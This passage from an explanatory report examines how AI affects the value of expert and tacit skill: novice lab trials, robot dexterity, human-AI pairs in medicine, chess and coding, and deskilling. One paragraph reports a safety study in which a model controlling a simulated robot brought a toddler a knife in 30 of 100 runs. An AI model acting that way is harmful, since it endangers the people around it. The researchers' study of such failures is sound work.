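However, writing a good brief takes less time than doing the job. An architect who can explain exactly what a client wants and get the drawings from a machine may need fewer colleagues. Supplying context would remain a valuable skill, but for fewer people. An organisation that records its client conversations might also eventually supply some of the context automatically.

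### What the work costs

An average attempt at a TasteVal task cost $282 with Opus 5.5, including fees for every AI system and chip rental. An expert's attempt cost $9,123, counting salary at $119 an hour. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best-scoring attempt. Comparing equal numbers of attempts therefore understates the model's advantage to a buyer, and an expert slightly better than the model would still have trouble competing on these tasks.

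The calculation is different for freelance projects, where trying the AI first on every one could lose money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on each of 100 projects from the Remote Labor Index, the total would be $15,000. About 16 of the results would be acceptable, and at the average price they would replace about $10,000 of human work. The AI would have to cost less than about $100 per project to save money. The client would also have to pay someone to find the 16 acceptable results, because the Center for AI Safety's automated judge was not good enough to do it.

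A client who knew in advance which projects the AI could handle would avoid most of this loss. Successes at the index's launch clustered in sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval, so a client can already roughly guess. If a $200 logo costs $50 in computing to attempt, trying the AI first saves money on average when it succeeds more than one time in four, and the client can see at a glance whether it has.

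## Trials of hands-on skill

The tests so far all ended in a document or a file. The argument that unwritten skill matters looks strongest for work that ends in a physical result, such as laboratory work, surgery and the building trades. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate procedures in biology laboratories depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people pick up from a mentor at the bench and which AI systems do not get from their training. If that is right, a beginner with the best language models should do little better at the bench than a beginner without them.

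### Novices at the bench

The research organisation Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, including YouTube, and the researchers blocked the AI tools they knew of.

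Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and nobody demonstrated any techniques. The five tasks ranged from measuring out small volumes of liquid to growing human cells and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and a panel of specialists and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished,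 the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results on partial progress are slightly clearer, and AI probably helped a little. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the control group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

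Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be hard for beginners, because mentors traditionally teach sterile technique and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the control group, which had internet access but no AI, completed it without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Videos show how fast to move and what a good result looks like, which written instructions convey badly.

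The trial therefore tests what language models add to the internet, a narrower question than whether a skill can be learnt without a teacher. Both groups could watch videos, so neither had to rely on text. The trial had no group with a mentor and no group of trained technicians, so it does not show how much better people do with conventional training. A laboratory would need that comparison to decide what an experienced technician is worth. Earlier hands-on studies do not provide it either. They had ten participants or fewer, and a pilot among employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory again compared an AI model with the internet.

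### Why better answers did not produce better experiments

The same generation of models did extremely well on written tests of laboratory skill. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions virologists wrote about practical laboratory problems. On the 107 questions that need no images, experts answered 21.1% correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, noted that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Active Site's trial, outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. The experts' low scores do not mean that they are bad at experiments, because at the bench they can look again, repeat a step or ask a colleague.

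Language models also help novices with written biology tasks. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people were losing some of the models' ability even on tasks that involved no physical work.

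Part of the loss comes from having to turn what one sees into a question. A test question or written brief supplies the important details, but a novice looking at a dish of cells has to work out what to mention. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a picture. OpenAI has begun to test how well models work from raw observations, with 100 tasks built on raw laboratory data and introduced in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The tasks use raw data partly because published figures leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with daily.

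A novice is also badly placed to spot a wrong answer, and the models gave many. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial's records of the DNA-assembly task, the one task where the internet-only group finished more often. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right components and the right method, which takes a computer and no manual skill. The trial's original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right components, because those were somewhere among the items they had asked for. The laboratory notebooks showed what people then used:

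| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 went to the bench with a plan that could not have worked, 17 never requested anything, and 17 had a workable plan. Among everyone with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. The original count included everyone with the right components, and about one in five of them succeeded, which made the shortage of manual skill look severe. The 41% rate could be too high an estimate of how others would do with a workable plan, since people who plan well may also be more careful with their hands.

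Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then done as well as the 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. More than two thirds of the group would still have failed, but a language model would have doubled the number of successes. A new trial would have to test whether this happens.

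Models, like people, can know a fact without applying it at the right moment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had at 20 real decision points and asked them what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The criteria are based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent would lose points for a better idea. Still, only an experienced scientist can give that sort of hint.

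Models have been more useful to people already trained in lab work. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5's changes to a routine laboratory method had raised the method's efficiency 79-fold. Even so, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

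### How robots learn manual skill

Every novice in the trial could already grip, pour and feel with their hands. A robot has to acquire those abilities, and text contains very little about them. Engineers get the missing data from remotely operated robots, video of people at work, and simulation.

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task from a distance, often hundreds of times. The robot records what its cameras saw and how the operator moved its joints, and a model learns to predict the movement from the images. As with logs of decisions, the operator doesn't have to explain anything. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist describes choosing tasks that he thought would require a sense of force, such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence taught its robots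 to do both from camera images alone, using more demonstrations. People do these tasks largely by feel, so the robots matched the result without the same skill.

Teleoperation is slow because an hour of demonstrations takes at least an hour of somebody's time. Film of people using their own hands is much cheaper, and companies have started to record workers to train robots. Tesla has paid people to perform tasks in motion-capture suits to train its Optimus robot. In 2025 the start-up Build AI released about 10,000 hours of video from cameras that factory workers wore on their heads. Such recordings show the order of the movements and what the work looks like at each stage, but not how hard the worker pressed, and a robot with three fingers cannot simply copy a hand with five. Both examples also mostly cover common tasks that many people can do, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone is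 capturing the rarer skills of master craftsmen.

Skills learnt in simulation can also carry over to real robots. *Simulation and Human Mocap*, a technical primer, describes HOVER, an NVIDIA controller that learnt to move a humanoid's whole body in simulation and then worked on a real robot without further training. Simulation suits walking and balance because the physics of rigid bodies is well understood. Cloth and living tissue are much harder to simulate accurately.

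Language models can then do the planning. Anthropic found that its models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. A system can therefore learn what to do from text and how to move from demonstrations or simulated practice.

### What robots could do in November 2026

The most practical demonstration took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reports that humanoid robots controlled by Google DeepMind's new model picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line required, with 96% success. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robots worked, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*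 (2026).

This is useful factory work, but it is far from a skilled trade, because the brackets were of known types and lay in known places. If the 96% refers to single brackets and a line needs 500 of them per shift, somebody would have to correct 20 mistakes. The same model did less well on some household tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate was 93% at closing a toolbox (up from 0% for its predecessor), 75% at moving a hanging mug to a table (up from 29%) and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (up from 0%).

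Errors also add up in skilled work, which combines many different movements. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 96% of the time and no mistake can be corrected, the job succeeds 44% of the time. To finish 96% of jobs, a robot would need to succeed at 99.8% of the steps. Electricians and surgeons reach high reliability partly by noticing and correcting their mistakes, and a single success rate does not show whether a robot can do that.

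The second November result, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), tested general-purpose language models by giving each one control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

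No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. The models succeeded mostly at tasks where the hard part is working out what to do, or where the objects are rigid. The scenes were also simulated, and real rooms are harder to work in. An electrician running cable through an old wall has to deal with soft materials, poor light and things he cannot see.

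An October test, reported in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, found the same pattern. Language models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of them at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it properly with both hands. The failure came from missing relational knowledge that anyone could have supplied, like the position of the capacitor in the TEA laser, rather than from a lack of dexterity.

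Models also seem to get worse at things they can do in writing when they act through a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on everyday situations, both as written descriptions and in control of a simulated robot. With written descriptions, the models almost always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. Still, as with the novices, performance on a written description was a poor guide to performance when the person or model had to perceive the situation first.

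Progress is fast, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks, across five sets of robot tasks, that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026 and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's overall ranking. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and robots are still slow. Playground calculates that if the recent pace continued, the best system would within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test for about $12 each, though three months is a short period from which to project a year.

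Robots are further from matching experts at surgery, though the same method works there too. In 2025 a Johns Hopkins University robot trained on recordings of surgeons performed one stage of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs and succeeded every time. Eight trials are a small sample, since a robot that failed one time in four would still have a 10% chance of succeeding in all of them. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing as a living patient's would.

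Laboratory robots are at a similar stage. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a robot model that can carry out several fixed laboratory procedures in simulation, and describes a "substantial" gap between its results and a system that scientists would trust with a real experiment. Real laboratories have contamination, drifting instruments and failures that nobody anticipated. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did some of the physical work in a real laboratory by writing and running the programs for a robot and its instruments, while experienced people designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results.

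### Which manual work keeps its value

Text can explain what to do, in what order and why, and by 2026 language models could supply most of this for routine laboratory work. Text conveys much less about what a healthy dish of cells looks like, and least about the movements themselves. Video can show much of what things should look like, as the internet-only novices demonstrated, and teleoperation and simulation can supply examples of movement. Force and texture are among the hardest things to record because cameras don't capture them, as are rare mishaps because they seldom happen during a demonstration. Robots can sometimes manage without force data, as with the key and the peanut butter, but nobody has shown how often.

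Unwritten skill protects high pay only where the work is difficult for machines and few people can do it, as with surgery or complicated electrical repairs. No language model that Artificial Analysis tested could reliably load a dishwasher, but nearly every adult can, so people may keep doing such work for years at low pay.

Manual skill could also become less scarce without robots. If a language model helps beginners learn in weeks what used to take a year beside a technician, more people can offer the skill. The 2025 trial suggests a small effect of this kind for one laboratory technique, but it detected none for the whole sequence. Technicians who do standard procedures are more exposed to this competition than those whom colleagues call when a procedure fails for no obvious reason.

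Whether a company records a skill also depends on the cost. Suppose teaching a robot a task takes 1,000 hours of demonstrations at $50 an hour, or $50,000. Spread over a million brackets, that is 5 cents each. Spread over 100 restorations of antique staircases, it is $500 each, and the second staircase may differ so much from the first that the demonstrations do not apply. Companies therefore have more reason to record work done in large volumes under similar conditions than work where each job is different. This gives some protection to people whose jobs vary, but the protection weakens as robots need fewer demonstrations for each new task. In Artificial Analysis' test, the models had only five practice attempts before they were scored.

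## Experts working with systems better than they are

A hospital whose AI system outperforms its doctors can still show a doctor the system's answer and leave the decision to the doctor. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that diagnostic tools with American regulatory approval typically work this way. The doctor's marginal value is then the difference between the pair's performance and the performance of the system alone.

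### When an override helps

Suppose a system that looks for fractures on scans is right 90% of the time. In 100 cases it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a doctor who accepts them all adds nothing. Suppose the doctor instead overrides 10 answers. The only possible answers are yes and no, so overriding a wrong answer repairs it and overriding a right one spoils it:

correct answers = 90 + repaired − spoiled

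If a system gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor overrides 10 of its answers, correcting seven errors and spoiling three right answers, the pair gets 94 right. With five of each it gets 90, and with three corrected and seven spoiled it gets 86. A doctor who picked the 10 at random would correct about one error and spoil about nine right answers, for a score of about 82. To improve on the system's score, the doctor has to override it in cases where it is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only a tenth of cases overall.

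Being good at reading scans does not guarantee this. Take a doctor who is right 80% of the time when working alone and whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Out of 100 cases they disagree on 26, and the doctor is right in 8 of those. A doctor who trusted his own reading in every disagreement would lower the score from 90 to 80. He can still help if he knows which few of the 26 he has good reason to be sure about, but this gets harder as the system improves:

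| System's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| 95% | 23 | 4 (17%) |
| 99% | 20.6 | 0.8 (4%) |

The doctor disagrees with the better system almost as often, but has a tenth as much to gain from it.

Researchers have measured how much people could add to an AI's accuracy and how much they do add. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that the humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. Sending questions to people when the model was unsure raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a larger potential gain. Committees of people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7%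 of 3,957 safety-related items, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. None of the methods tested reliably came close to 78.0%, and people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people without it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a human-AI pair's advantage to be temporary. In its model, the pair outperforms both of its members only while the AI is good enough to help the person but not good enough to replace them. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the shorter this period is, and with enough overlap it never occurs.

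### Chess with engines

Chess players have the longest experience of working with systems better than they are. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the next year Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments later let players use any computers they liked. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers eight such events between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first, beating grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they worked with their machines. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters, but they knew which engine to trust in which kind of position.

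That skill was useful as long as engines made mistakes that a person could learn to recognise. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, shows what happened afterwards. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a veteran player, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and its author won a North American event with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of the games in the 34th world championship final had finished by August 2026, 20 months after it began, and all of them were draws.

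Most experts think perfect play leads to a draw, so when both players use engines that hardly ever err, neither has much to correct. The finalists may still add something despite the draws, since a player who always sent in the engine's first suggestion might occasionally lose. But no finalist has yet added enough to beat another. People still enjoy the game, and entries to the championship's preliminary round rose by about 23% in 2026.

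Face-to-face chess still rewards human judgement because players can't consult engines during the game and the opponent is a person. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes young grandmasters who exploit the way engines look for the best move without considering which positions a human opponent would find hard. Their expertise remains valuable because they use it to find those positions, which engines aren't designed to do.

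### Averages over many experiments

Chess is an extreme case, so evidence from other tasks matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, most of them with AI that predated chatbots. Human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, breaks down the results by who was stronger. Adding AI improved on people's own performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were stronger, while adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own when the AI was stronger.

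In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But the pairs did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

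The second figure rests on only 171 results, because fewer than one experiment result in ten came with a score for the AI alone. Without that score, a study can show that AI helps experts, but not that experts help the AI, which is what an employer needs to know when deciding whether to keep paying them. The figure may also be slightly too pessimistic, because the standard is the better of two noisy scores, and the better score is more likely to have been raised by chance. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

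Human-AI pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since those experiments also differed in other ways, but it makes sense because a person who does a separate part of the work isn't second-guessing a better system.

### Doctors with a language model

Doctors working with an AI system can do worse than the system does alone. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with a language model scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

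Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reasoned that the physicians had not known how to use the model. They built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment and pointed out where it disagreed with the physician's. The 70 physicians in this trial scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they saw it second, against 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the score of either group that used it. The improved procedure therefore brought physicians up to about the model's level, but not past it.

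*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger gap on a harder test. The trial gave 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, complex cases with open-ended answers. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctors corrected only 85 of these after seeing its suggestion. Only one right answer became wrong because of a bad suggestion.

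Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to apply the override arithmetic to real decisions. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer and the sources it cited. The assistant ran on an open model, Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the best available. The physicians repaired 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, a clear gain for them. But the published counts also show what would have happened if they had done nothing except copy the assistant:

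| Who decides | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians who have seen the assistant's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| The assistant alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Someone who always knows which of the two is right | 692 | 94.0% |

The last row shows that the physicians were right in 48 cases where the assistant was wrong, and they kept their own answer in 31 of them. But they ended up with a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where only the assistant was initially right. Compared with always accepting the assistant's answer, they therefore lost more correct answers in the second group than they gained in the first.

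Physicians were also less likely to resist the assistant's wrong answers when its sources seemed to support them. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

### Radiologists and pathologists

To study why experts combine their judgement with a machine's so badly, Agarwal and colleagues hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with the predictions of an AI system trained on about 250,000 images. The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the system's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions improved accuracy when the system gave a disease a low probability, but reduced it when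 the system gave an intermediate one.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two errors. The radiologists gave the system's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image. For example, if a shadow on an X-ray puts the odds of pneumonia at four to one, or 80%, those odds don't change when both the radiologist and the system notice it. A radiologist who counts the system's opinion as new evidence would wrongly raise the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%. Correcting these errors might make the pair better than either alone, since the best statistical combination of the two was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, while radiologists still make these errors, a hospital should usually give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist with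 AI help.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data using more diseases and a different measure of accuracy and found a small gain, from 90.09% to 90.61%, or about five fewer errors in 1,000 judgements. The gain was larger for less accurate radiologists. Among equally accurate radiologists, it was larger for those whose confidence matched how often they were right, which makes sense if the main difficulty is knowing when to defer to the AI.

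Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who used an AI tool that flags blood clots in the lungs, across 117,063 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second. These figures don't show whether they had learnt when the tool was right or had become less careful. The radiologists also sometimes diagnosed clots that the tool had not flagged. Among patients with such a diagnosis who had another scan within 30 days, 54% then had no clot according to both the radiologist and the tool. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clots.

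The errors that remain are often ones that people make too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists who saw a wrong prediction from the AI made the same wrong diagnosis 93 times and the right one 26 times. But in 81 of those 93 cases they had also been wrong without the AI, so it had misled them in only 12. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions about mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong, and told them that the suggestions came from an AI. The least experienced group got about 80% of cases right when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, at 82% and 46%, but was still wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

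### Developers who worked faster and slower

Doctors in these trials knew little about the machine's track record. Software developers use AI every day and see at once whether the code runs, but they can also misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

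The AI of that time was not better than these developers at working on their own projects, which it did not know in detail as they did. The more lasting lesson is that they badly misjudged its usefulness. If experts can't tell whether a tool has saved them time, they probably can't judge dependably when to rely on it either.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began repeating the experiment with 57 developers and newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and newly recruited ones were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.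 The study measures speed on tasks that developers still directed, so it does not show what the AI would have achieved without them.

### What the expert has that the machine lacks

Experts do sometimes improve on a stronger AI system, but how long they can keep doing so depends on the source of their advantage. In one condition of the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the patient's clinical history (the reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results). This brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' judgement, while the AI's predictions brought no average gain. The AI had only the image because, according to Agarwal and colleagues, privacy law and logistics kept the history out of its training. But the history was already on file, so a hospital with permission and a data connection could give it to a newer system, and the radiologists would lose that advantage.

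Private information is a weaker source of income than skill because an expert can hand it over in a sentence or a file, and often the person who has it is not the expert. A receptionist, for example, may know that a patient can't afford a drug. Patients and clients change, so somebody has to keep collecting the information. Some of it also takes skill to collect: a nurse who notices a change in a patient's colour has to know that it matters before she can report it.

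Skill is harder to hand over, but a system may be able to use an expert's skill without the expert being in charge. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) compared 11 radiologists with a model on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to patients with and without the feature being assessed. The radiologists scored 0.698 alone and 0.743 with the model's help, while the model scored 0.824 alone and 0.841 with theirs. The model gained about 2 points from the radiologists' opinions, but radiologists who used the model's opinion still scored 8 points below the model alone. When the model makes the final decision, the expert's skill still has some value as a source of data. This arrangement also leaves a record of every opinion, which developers could use to try to teach the model the rest of the skill.

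An expert can also improve on a system's accuracy by recognising a mistake that it makes repeatedly. If a system made 10 errors per 100 cases, and 4 were of one kind that an expert could recognise on sight, such as mistaking a surgical clip for a fracture, overriding only those 4 would raise accuracy from 90% to 94% without adding new errors. The freestyle champions did something similar with their engines, as did the accountant Maya when she caught totals for the wrong period. Such knowledge is valuable until the developers fix the fault, which they can find from the expert's own corrections.

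In other tasks, people and machines make different enough mistakes that the pair does better than either alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) had participants decide how much stock to order, with advice from a language model that had seen the output of a standard planning algorithm. Averaged over three versions of the problem, these teams scored 0.534. The better of the two alternatives, people with only the algorithm or the language model with only the algorithm, scored 0.484, so the team was about 10% ahead. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study used models available by early 2026, and the pair keeps its lead only if AI has not since improved enough to catch the same mistakes itself.

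### Learning from the machine

An expert who can't improve on a machine's answers may still be able to learn from them. AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules and could not explain its moves, so its knowledge was tacit in much the same way as a master's. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to ideas missing from human games. They kept the ideas that another program could learn from examples, reasoning that a person might learn them too. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas, and studied AlphaZero's choices. All four improved when they were tested again on new positions. The study was too small to establish how large the effect is, or whether it would help players win games, but it does show that some of a machine's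 unstated knowledge can pass to people.

Larger studies suggest that this also happens without special teaching. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Move quality hardly changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victories in 2016. Players also began to play more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were more often good ones. The improvement remained when the researchers left out openings taken directly from AI, so players were not only copying AlphaGo's moves. In chess, a study by Strittmatter and colleagues that Stafford discusses in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* found that the share of best moves had risen for 125 years, and rose faster for players born after about 1980, who could learn with engines at home. Those players also had better databases and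 often started younger, so engines may not explain all of the faster improvement.

Go and chess professionals earn their living by beating other people, so understanding the game better is worth money to them even if a phone plays better than they do. A radiologist who learns from a machine that reads scans better also gains skill, but a clinic that already has the machine has little reason to pay more for that skill.

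### Whether the skill lasts

Experts have to stay good at their work to catch a machine's rare mistakes. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

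The study was not randomised, so the patients, the season or something else at the centres may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may still have known how to spot adenomas but looked less hard because they had got used to a green box on the screen.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors each performed colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, with it, and after the researchers had taken it away. Across 5,013 procedures, the share in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was as follows:

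| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Several of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. The two studies leave it uncertain whether routine use of AI weakens experienced doctors' skill within months, and neither followed doctors who had relied on it for years.

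The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on factories and power stations. Designers automate the parts of a process they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for trouble. When trouble comes, the operator must take over a process that is already behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than running it normally. But operators who only watch lose practice, and they find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge noted that the operators of her time still relied on skills they had learned under manual control, which their successors would have no chance to learn. Ide's model of lost apprenticeship describes the same problem with AI.

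Checking a system's work can become harder as the system improves. A doctor who checks 40 scans a day encounters four errors a day if the system is right 90% of the time, but only one every two and a half days if it is right 99% of the time, and may have trouble staying attentive enough to notice it. However, the operators Bainbridge described were needed because the machines of the 1980s could not handle emergencies at all. Where the machine is better even at difficult cases, as engines are in chess, losing the skill does little harm unless the machine breaks down or encounters cases very different from its training data.

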